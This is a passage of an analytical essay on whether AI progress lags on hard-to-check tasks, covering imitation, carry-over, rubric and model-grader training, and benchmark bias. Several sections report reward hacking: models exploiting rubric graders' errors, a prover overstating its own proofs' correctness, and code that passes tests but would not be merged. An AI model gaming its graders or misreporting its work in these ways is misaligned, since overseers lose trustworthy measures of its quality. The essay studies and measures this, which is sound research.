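Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, provide a good test for writing, because they changed the examples without adding a verifier. They asked AI models and graduates of leading creative-writing programmes for passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. In one version, the models got only instructions and a few examples. In the other, the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of one author at a time. Readers then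 compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they thought the AI passage was better written, with the figures for instructions only converted from the study's odds ratios:

| Readers | Instructions and a few examples | Training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of writing programmes | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers with a college education | About 57% | 70% |

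Better examples were enough to raise AI's writing from well below that of the trained writers to slightly above it. This fits the argument about the level of examples, because the model had learned from authors more accomplished than the writers it beat. Nobody compared its passages with new work by those authors, and good passages of 450 words do not show that it could write a good novel.

But a model can also take a skill further without a verifier. In the persuasion experiments, a model could match experts message for message and still beat them by producing more. A model can also combine what many people know. Suppose five translators are deciding whether a remark is ironic, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 94% of the time, so a model that learns to give the majority's answer will be better than any of the five. This doesn't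 correct mistakes that most translators share. A reward model can help too, as it did with persuasion, if its scores are good enough.

### Has progress levelled off?

If the argument about examples is right, progress on these skills should slow once models match the good examples they have. Some evidence on creativity supports this. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave 14 models two standard tests in early 2025 and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. In one test, on unusual uses of everyday objects, every model's average score was higher than the average person's, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of people.

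Patel, Crossman and colleagues found in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) that answers to open-ended requests became less varied over three years of models. This is a bad sign for originality, though it doesn't mean that each answer is worse. *CreativityPrism* (2025), by contrast, reports that newer models score higher on creativity. However, many of its measures reward text that differs from earlier text, which may favour models with more recent training data.

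Everyday writing has had less careful study. Cát Tiên, in *Why GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are superior in programming but less creative*, repeats the news site TechCrunch's claim that AI was hardly better at writing emails than a year before, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. The study of coaching messages doesn't track the quality of advice over time, so it can't show whether advice has stopped improving.

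Persuasion clearly improved. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, over a third more. The researchers believe that the two versions were the same size and differed only in their later training. The result shows that a hard-to-check skill can keep improving quickly after models are already good at it, but not which training changes helped. OpenAI may have used better examples, preference training or verifiers for other tasks.

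### From mastery to passing experts

If imitation usually takes AI to about the level of its examples, we can't use verifier's law to predict which tasks AI will master first, because AI can become competent at a hard-to-check task early if people have left enough good examples. The law would have to be limited to predicting where AI will first surpass experts. This narrower claim fits board games well and also fits the recent results in mathematics.

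Text-based persuasion is a possible exception. AI beat the elite debaters around the end of 2025, about when it was starting to solve open problems in mathematics. Whether this counts against the narrower claim depends on whether AI may use its greater speed, because without it, AI only tied with the coached debaters. The choice of judges also matters, because general readers had already rated AI given instructions and a few examples above trained writers, while the trained writers still strongly preferred human work.

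Researchers could test the claim by repeating the writing experiment with newer models, the same books and no reliable grader in training. They would need to compare the AI passages with new, unpublished work by the award-winning authors. If expert readers consistently preferred the AI passages, imitation would have surpassed its examples in quality as well as speed, which would also be evidence against the narrower claim.

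## Whether gains carry over to tasks that are hard to check

Imitation is one way for AI to learn a skill that no program can score. Another is carry-over, in which training on checkable tasks makes a model better at tasks it never practised. If carry-over is strong, ease of checking may determine what labs train on but have little effect on what AI can eventually do.

### A ratio for carry-over

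A simple way to measure carry-over is to compare how much of the gap a model closes on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. The gap is the difference between its score before training and a reference score, such as an expert's.

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before)

carry-over ratio = share closed on untrained hard-to-check tasks ÷ share closed on trained checkable tasks

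Suppose that training on mathematics raises a model's score on competition problems from 50 to 80, closing 60% of the gap to a reference score of 100. The model never practised essays, but its essay score rises from 40 to 52 on a scale where experts average 100, closing 20% of that gap. The carry-over ratio is the second share divided by the first, 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that the untrained skill closed the same share of its gap as the trained one, and a negative ratio would mean that the training made the untrained skill worse.

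The result depends a lot on the reference. If the judges compared the essays with those of good students, who average 70, the model would have closed 40% of the gap and the ratio would double to 0.67.

A proper measurement also needs a control. Suppose a copy of the model gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary text and closes 15% of the essay gap and 10% of the mathematics gap. Practice in mathematics then accounts for only 5 of the 20 points on essays and 50 of the 60 on mathematics, so the ratio falls to 0.1.

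### Why outsiders can't calculate it for the leading models

Calculating the ratio requires knowing which tasks a model wasn't trained on, and labs rarely disclose this. If a new model writes much better legal memos, its training in mathematics may have carried over, or the lab may have paid lawyers to grade thousands of memos and trained the model on those grades.

Labs have commercial reasons for this secrecy. When Anthropic removed evidence from the November assessment of its research, it told METR that it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

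Benchmarks don't settle whether gains carry over, because a lab can train on tasks like the ones in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that public documentation describes every task in HCAST, the source of many of METR's original tasks. By the essay's count, only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A lab could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests, and the result would look like general progress on long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six. The essay suggests that this may reflect labs' caution over hacking skills in early 2025 more than the model's ability to do long tasks.

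### Experiments with open models

Researchers can avoid this problem by training an open model themselves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first looked at more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved at other things. But the models differed in many ways, so the team then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions, and another by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers.

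The copy trained by reinforcement improved in other subjects as well as mathematics. The copy trained by imitation also got better at mathematics, but it often got worse at general tasks. Imitation changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement did. This makes sense because reinforcement mostly adjusts how often a model does things it could already do, while imitating other text may overwrite useful behavior.

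Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation). In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model learned to navigate with compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, for the versions of the tasks that used only text:

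| Task | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning closed 57% of the gap to a perfect score in navigation, but only 4% in the card game. So gains can carry over very little even when the new task differs from the old one by a single rule.

Carry-over also depends on what the model already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of checkable task. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved readily when the models practised something else, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much less unless the models practised those tasks directly. Their explanation is that models see far more mathematics,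 code and science in their original training text. If that's right, practice on checkable tasks largely helps a model use knowledge it took from human writing, and carry-over should be weakest where there is little such writing.

A serious limitation of these experiments is that nearly all the tests were checkable too. They show that practising mathematics can make a model better at science questions, but not that it makes the model better at choosing a research project. The closest evidence comes from R1-Zero, which made very large gains in mathematics but still wrote poorly, so its carry-over ratio for writing was probably low. Later models write better, but their developers also trained them on writing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement carried over from other tasks.

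### METR's judgment tasks

The evidence on the leading models is less controlled but closer to the skills in dispute. Some of it comes from the two judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, which were designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful. Faisal describes this as a failure of usability, meaning that no design was good enough for METR to use in its own research. Yet according to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both reports can be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need in practice.

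But "clearly below" and "borderline above" are verbal grades, so nobody can say what share of a gap a model closes by moving from one to the other. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI has figures for tasks that its own researchers give to coding agents in their work, rather than tasks designed as a benchmark. Among those that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help, up from 23% in March.

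The mix of tasks may have changed in the meantime, which could bias the result in either direction. Researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which jobs agents can handle and stop delegating the others, which would exaggerate the progress.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. In Udinmwen's report, for example, the agents are weak on inference code, and the lack of a check isn't the cause. These data are more useful for studying how AI copes with messy, loosely specified work than for comparing checkable tasks with hard-to-check ones.

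In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

### Research with a score to aim at

AI is already very good at some of the judgment that research requires. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one kind in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent did the programming for every model, so coding skill couldn't explain differences between the models.

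Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. At that ratio, the model would need about 43 hours of experiments to match an expert's 100. The best model's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would have matched the best experts' less than four months earlier.

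In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to make small open models less prone to ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Both studies had a measurable aim. An agent trying to make a model less sycophantic can test a method, see whether sycophancy became rarer, and try another. Greenblatt thinks the same cycle of testing and repair makes agents so good at software tasks that can be checked. The agent still needs judgment to pick the next experiment, but it can soon tell from the results if it chose badly.

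Some of this success may be carry-over from tasks that are easier to check, since the design of an experiment is hard to score on its own even when its result is easy to score. But labs do a lot of AI research and have strong reasons to train models on it, so the success could also come from direct practice.

### Choosing between research ideas

*TastyBench*, an earlier project on research judgment, describes tactical taste as "choosing how to climb the mountain". Tactical taste includes designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. *TasteVal* mainly tests this skill. Choosing which research direction to pursue is different, because the first useful feedback may come after months of work.

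Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to this second skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Such a choice has no answer key, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers and worked hard to find cases where the researchers agreed.

They started with 93 human-written proposals and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, then had the model write new proposals to answer them all. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from someone misreading the proposal.

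Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence afterwards. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model covered about 37% of the distance between guessing and the human figure. Even that may overstate its ability, because with 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are very strong agents.

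Newer models did no better in a November rerun of TASTE. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

Fable 5 did better, scoring 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal that answers its question well may not be worth a year of work.

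A reader on LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither people nor Fable a fair chance to think. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and said that Fable used very few tokens and couldn't search the web. This is a reasonable objection to treating the scores as the limit of what models can do. Longer reasoning has helped enormously in mathematics, but a model working on mathematics can often test its reasoning as it goes.

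A more basic problem is that the researchers may be wrong. A model that spotted a flaw they had all missed would lose a point. One alternative is to compare a model's predictions with what happens later. *TastyBench* tried this with citations and found that models did poorly at predicting which papers would gain them, but it also suggested that citations may be a bad measure of a paper's quality.

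Another option is to use far more proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. With that many, the margin of error for a model near chance would be about 3 percentage points instead of 10. But soundness is about whether a method is valid, so a model could do well on this test and still be unable to identify which valid projects matter.

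The same division appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This evidence is useful because it comes from a field outside AI research, one where labs have probably done less targeted training. The result also fits Ord's doubts about whether AI can find important questions in mathematics.

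### Flat, slower or later

If hard-to-check skills only lag behind checkable ones, they should follow the same curve after a fixed delay. For example, if the time horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months and hard-to-check tasks are a year behind, the horizon on checkable tasks will always be eight times as long. But if the horizon on hard-to-check tasks doubles only every eight months, the eightfold gap will grow to about 23-fold after another year. If that horizon stays flat, the gap will grow to 64-fold.

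The best evidence for slower progress is Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal horizon with METR's chart, but much of the internal work was software. METR's evaluation-design task and Anthropic's test of next steps in research sessions both show improvement but not how fast it is, so they fit either a delay or slower progress.

Choosing between research ideas is the only task on which models do not appear to have improved, and the test is too small to be sure. With 92 pairs, two models' scores have to differ by about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is more than half the gap between guessing and the researchers' own level of agreement, so a considerable improvement could have gone undetected.

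Progress on hard-to-check work is probably uneven, and fastest where the work eventually produces a result that somebody can measure. AI is getting better at designing experiments about as quickly as it is at anything else, even though there is no answer key for which experiment to run next. It has improved much less, if at all, at deciding what is worth studying. We can't tell from the leading models' gains how much of this progress is due to carry-over, because labs may have trained directly on the skills that improved. The controlled experiments show that carry-over is real, but they have barely tested it on work that a program can't score.

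## Rubrics and model graders as substitutes for a checker

If practice on checkable tasks doesn't carry over well enough to hard-to-check ones, developers have to train models on the hard-to-check tasks directly. The usual method is to replace one difficult question, such as whether some medical advice is good, with a list of easier ones, such as whether it recommends a safe dose. A language model answers the easier questions, and the training program turns its answers into a reward.

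### The rubric reward

In the basic version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and third. The answer's reward is (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. Training then continues as in RLVR. An answer key is a rubric with a single criterion.

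These three criteria allow seven different scores instead of two, so a rubric gives partial credit. The 14 requirements in the test of reproducing an AI safety experiment did the same.

Experts can write the criteria themselves, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. That takes a lot of expert time, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria from a reference answer to each question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be smaller. A grader can look for "about 150" without knowing much medicine, so the reference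 answer largely serves as an answer key.

When a model grades with a single overall score, its instructions don't specify which qualities matter, and length or neat formatting may affect the result. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example. A model asked to grade two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?" gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. When it used a checklist that covered the accuracy and completeness of the translation, it gave them 95 and 0.

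### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers during training. Their best version did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a version trained on a single score from 1 to 10. The GPQA-Diamond gain is easier to trust because multiple-choice scores hardly depend on a grader's opinion, while the HealthBench answers were also graded by GPT-4o-mini.

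Another of their experiments shows where the HealthBench gain came from. Training on a single score gave 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using criteria written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came with the reference answer alone. Criteria written without reference answers gave only 32.0%. Models did better overall when the grader read all the criteria and then gave one score than when the weighted formula set the score.

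The checklist researchers worked with 130,000 user requests to chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter model looked at answers of varying quality, wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways they could fail, and then used the questions to grade new answers. Small programs checked things that language models judge badly, such as how often a letter appears. Of the methods compared, only checklists improved the trained model on all five tests. But on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, an ordinary reward model raised the score from 33.5 to 44.8, while checklists raised it only to 36.2. Checklists had the clearest advantage on requests that contained specific instructions to check.

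Some methods need no grader but still need a reference answer. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the model write its reasoning, then replace its answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer, so reasoning that makes it 60% probable gets a reward of 0.6, and reasoning that makes it 10% probable gets 0.1. When only one answer is right, a perfect verifier would give the same rewards on average, but each attempt would get 1 or 0, partly by luck.

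Rewarding a model for the probability it gives a known answer works best when the answer is short, because the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together. If each token has a probability of 90%, a six-token answer has a probability of 53% and a 100-token answer about 0.003%. Zhou and colleagues used only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (2025) reports that even a length-adjusted version of this product is too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. These methods extend training to subjects such as law and chemistry, but only to questions with known answers.

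A model can also grade itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2, a large open model released in July 2025. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the model compared pairs of its own answers against internal rubrics for subjective tasks such as creative writing. The announcement on Kimi's website gives research reports as another typical task without a verifiable reward. Moonshot combined self-grading with verifiable rewards, so Kimi K2's strong benchmark results don't show how much the self-grading contributed.

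### Rubrics that change during training

Fixed criteria become less useful as a model learns to meet them. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore used GPT-4.1 to keep writing new criteria while a small model was trained to search the web and write long reports. GPT-4.1 saw several reports on the same question and the search results behind each, so it had more information than the small model had when writing any one report. It could also add criteria that penalized tricks such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The training program dropped any criterion on which all the reports scored the same.

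The resulting model averaged 65.6 on four tests of long reports and answers, about the same as OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research, at 64.9. But those tests use rubrics too, so part of the gain may come from learning what rubrics tend to reward.

Fiction is a harder case because a story has no reference answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, with a frozen copy of that model as the grader. The grader compared two stories at a time on one criterion, such as the plot. For each criterion, a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other seven stories in its group.

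Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the total weight, while the older ones shared the other half. If a story won 5 of its 7 comparisons on the newest criterion and averaged 3 of 7 on the older ones, its reward was 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.57. They chose 100 steps because when they trained on one criterion for longer, scores on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

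Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to its earlier version's 70.5% of the time. This is probably the best evidence that grading can improve a subjective skill, because people confirmed the gain and the training didn't use a stronger model. In automated comparisons, however, the trained model won only 40% of the time against an untrained model twice its size, and 28% against one 3.5 times its size.

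The table gives one main result for each method that researchers tested against a clear baseline:

| Method | Model trained | Grader | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written from reference answers | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, 1,000 questions | 23.9% with a single score | 35.9% |
| Checklists | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and programs | InFoBench, on following instructions | 78.1 before training | 84.1 |
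| Probability of the reference answer | Qwen3-8B-Base | None | MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 65.9% with a model as verifier | 67.2% |
| Evolving rubrics | Qwen3-8B, after imitation | GPT-4.1-mini | Four tests of long reports and answers | 53.9 before reinforcement | 65.6 |
| Rubric curriculum | Qwen3-4B | Frozen copy of itself | FictionBench, win rate against the original model | 57.5% with a fixed rubric | 73.9% |

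### Are written proofs hard to check?

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, presented the result as progress on hard-to-verify tasks, because such proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade.

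Critics objected that proofs are still fairly easy to check, because in principle a computer can check any proof once someone translates it into a formal language. The new technique may therefore have relied on a structure that most hard-to-check tasks lack. OpenAI also hadn't explained whether the model had practised writing proofs or had learned the skill from other tasks. The critics cared more about whether AI could act sensibly in messy real situations, and thought the result provided little evidence about that.

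A defender replied that proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers, and that OpenAI's models had long been much worse at proofs. But he had no strong view on whether the technique would work for other tasks that experts can judge in a few hours with high agreement.

Proofs are a borderline case by Wei's criteria because their correctness is objective, but checking them is slow and hard to do at scale. A model grader can check many proofs quickly.

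OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published one four months later. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader and a prover in these steps:

1. Mathematicians gave model-written proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they had fatal ones.
2. A grader learned to list each proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
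3. A second grader checked whether the faults were real. Without it, the first could have earned full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons.
4. The prover learned to write proofs that the first grader scored highly.

The prover also had to assess its own work. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws in them. DeepSeek therefore used the reward

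reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The model earns 0 for a worthless proof if it claims the proof is correct, and 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong with it. It earns 1 for a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the grader had to improve too. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second grader to confirm any faults. In the last two rounds, this process entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. Repeated readings can catch faults that a single reading usually misses. If each reading has a 5% chance of spotting a fault, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about 4% of the time. But readings by the same model aren't independent, and they will all miss a fault that the model can't recognize.

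DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these scores don't depend on the grader that trained the model. The results are good evidence that a trained grader can replace slow experts when the experts agree on what counts as right.

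### What limits a model grader

A model can learn from its own grading only if it picks out good answers better than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues measure this by letting a model choose the best of several answers it has written:

gap = average quality of the chosen answers − average quality of all its answers

If a model's stories average 50 points and the ones it picks as best average 56, the gap is 6. If it picks no better than chance, the gap is zero and it can't learn anything from its own choices. Motwani and colleagues found a positive gap for fiction, and a larger one in a larger model. For choosing between research proposals, the gap may be close to zero, since even the best model in *TASTE* did only somewhat better than guessing.

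Many of the experiments avoided this problem by using a grader stronger than the model being trained. The checklist grader, for example, had ten times as many parameters as the model it graded. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the stronger model's knowledge. A lab training the world's best model has no stronger grader to use.

A rubric can also leave out something important, and a better grader can't fix that. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with an accurate grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.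 About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including things such as facts or warnings, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. The judges were all AI models, so doctors might have disagreed with them.

Models also tend to learn to exploit the grader's mistakes during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as a rise in the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by scoring the same answers with a stronger grader throughout training. If the training grader always scores 5 points too high, the difference between the two scores stays constant, but if the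 model is learning to exploit the grader, the difference grows. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-4o-mini, the grader in the original rubric experiments. Of the medical criteria that it newly marked as met, all three stronger judges rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The model trained with it still ended up better on HealthBench than it started, though it lost a quarter of its peak gain.

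### New territory or half-checkable tasks?

Much of this progress has been on tasks that were already partly checkable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, call many tasks involving images "partially verifiable". They use a program to check the criteria with definite answers and leave the rest to a model grader. Rubrics can also help on tasks with an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using them in mathematics to penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

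Developers can also change the task to suit the grader. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that open-ended questions lead to vague criteria, so they rewrote the questions as specific scenarios that a grader could evaluate. This gives the model a more useful reward, but the model then practises a somewhat different task from the one that was hard to check.

Research plans are further from having a checker. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that training with rubrics produced plans that were better on many criteria but also more complicated. Experts compared plans only in machine learning, and nobody tested the plans by carrying them out. The paper also suggests that the training may have brought out an ability the model already had.

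So far, graders have mostly helped with tasks that were already partly checkable. They make judging faster and cheaper and give partial credit, which is enough when experts agree and the main obstacle is the experts' time. They can't settle what counts as good when experts disagree. The results for fiction suggest they can still help in such cases, but nobody has shown that they can help a leading model surpass the best human work.

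To find out, a lab could take one strong model and a range of tasks, from those on which experts nearly always agree to those on which they often disagree. For each task, it would train one copy of the model with rubric rewards and another on good human examples, using equal computing power. The grader should be no stronger than the model. Experts who hadn't seen the rubrics would then compare the two copies' work with each other and with professionals' work. If graders can replace a checker only on tasks that are already partly checkable, the advantage of rubric training should disappear as experts' agreement falls.

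The researchers would have to correct for disagreement among the experts, because it makes real improvements look smaller. Suppose the rubric-trained copy's work is better in 80% of pairs. Experts who recognize the better work 90% of the time will prefer that copy in 74% of pairs, and experts who recognize it only 60% of the time will prefer that copy in 56%. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the second result would be barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. For research plans, the lab could carry out a random sample from each copy and count how many produced a useful result, instead of relying on opinion.

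## What benchmarks can and cannot show

Much of the evidence that AI improves fastest at checkable tasks comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models. A benchmark becomes widely used only if people can easily score every new model on it. Sceptics therefore suspect that progress looks fastest on checkable tasks partly because those are the tasks researchers keep testing.

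### Which skills get a benchmark

Wei uses benchmarks to support verifier's law, since most of them are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he also makes the sceptics' main point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he writes that "benchmarks that don't meet criteria #1-4 would struggle to become popular". The criteria are objective truth, speed, scale and low noise. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, solved benchmarks will mostly be checkable tasks even if AI is improving just as fast at everything else.

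Suppose there are 100 skills, half of them checkable, and that 90% of the checkable ones have a benchmark but only 10% of the others do. That makes 45 checkable benchmarks and 5 others. The table shows what researchers would record in a year if AI gained 10 points on every skill, and if it gained only 2 points on the hard-to-check ones:

| | AI gains 10 points on every skill | AI gains 10 points on checkable skills, 2 on others |
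|---|---|---|
| Points recorded on checkable skills | 450 | 450 |
| Points recorded on other skills | 50 | 10 |
| Checkable skills' share of recorded progress | 90% | 98% |
| Average gain on a hard-to-check benchmark | 10 | 2 |

In the first case, 90% of the recorded progress is on checkable skills, even though AI improved equally at all skills. In the second, where checkable skills improve faster, the share is only a little higher. Counting breakthroughs therefore makes it hard to tell the two cases apart, but comparing the average gain on the five hard-to-check benchmarks makes it easy.

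Selection in what gets tested can explain why most news of AI progress is about mathematics and code. It can't explain why AI does worse on the hard-to-check skills that do get tested, unless those skills are unusual for their kind. We would learn more about this disputed gap from a few good human-graded tests than from another dozen automatic ones.

The tested skills may well be unusual, because researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind. A test that every model fails or passes is of little use for comparing them. *General capability*, an essay from August 2026, argues that this selection of skills could distort trends as well as levels. It suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons may come from a measurement flaw they share, in which case the two measures don't confirm each other. That would weaken Epoch AI's study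 of acceleration, which relied on both.

### What a passing score means

A separate bias affects checkable tasks themselves. Even where a program can score the work, the score may overstate how useful the work is.

In an August 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code, an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR examined 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had gaps in the documentation.

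METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix those four. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a typical task, so the agent may have saved a good deal of work even though it never finished a task. The estimates were rough, and both projects had unusually high standards.

Some of the faults were also easy to check for. Three of the four passing attempts had problems such as bad formatting, which standard programs can detect. The automatic score was too high partly because it left out such checks, so a better verifier would have closed some of the gap.

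A larger study followed in March 2026. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to code from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that many labs cited when advertising their models. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents had only one try, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after reviewers commented on it.

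Maintainers also reject some human-written changes, so METR included human work as a baseline, according to LeadDev. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI ones, the AI acceptance rate would be 50% of the human baseline, although the raw rate is only 40%.

daily.dev's summary of the study says that merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. It also reports weaker evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly. The second finding matters more here. A constant gap would mean that automatic scores are too high but still show the right rate of progress, while a growing gap would mean that AI is learning to pass tests faster than it is learning to write good code.

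The coding company Cognition has since released *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That score isn't directly comparable with METR's figure, which covers only changes that had already passed a set of tests. Now that mergeability has a score, labs can train for it, and verifier's law predicts that the score will rise quickly.

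### When the benchmark hides progress

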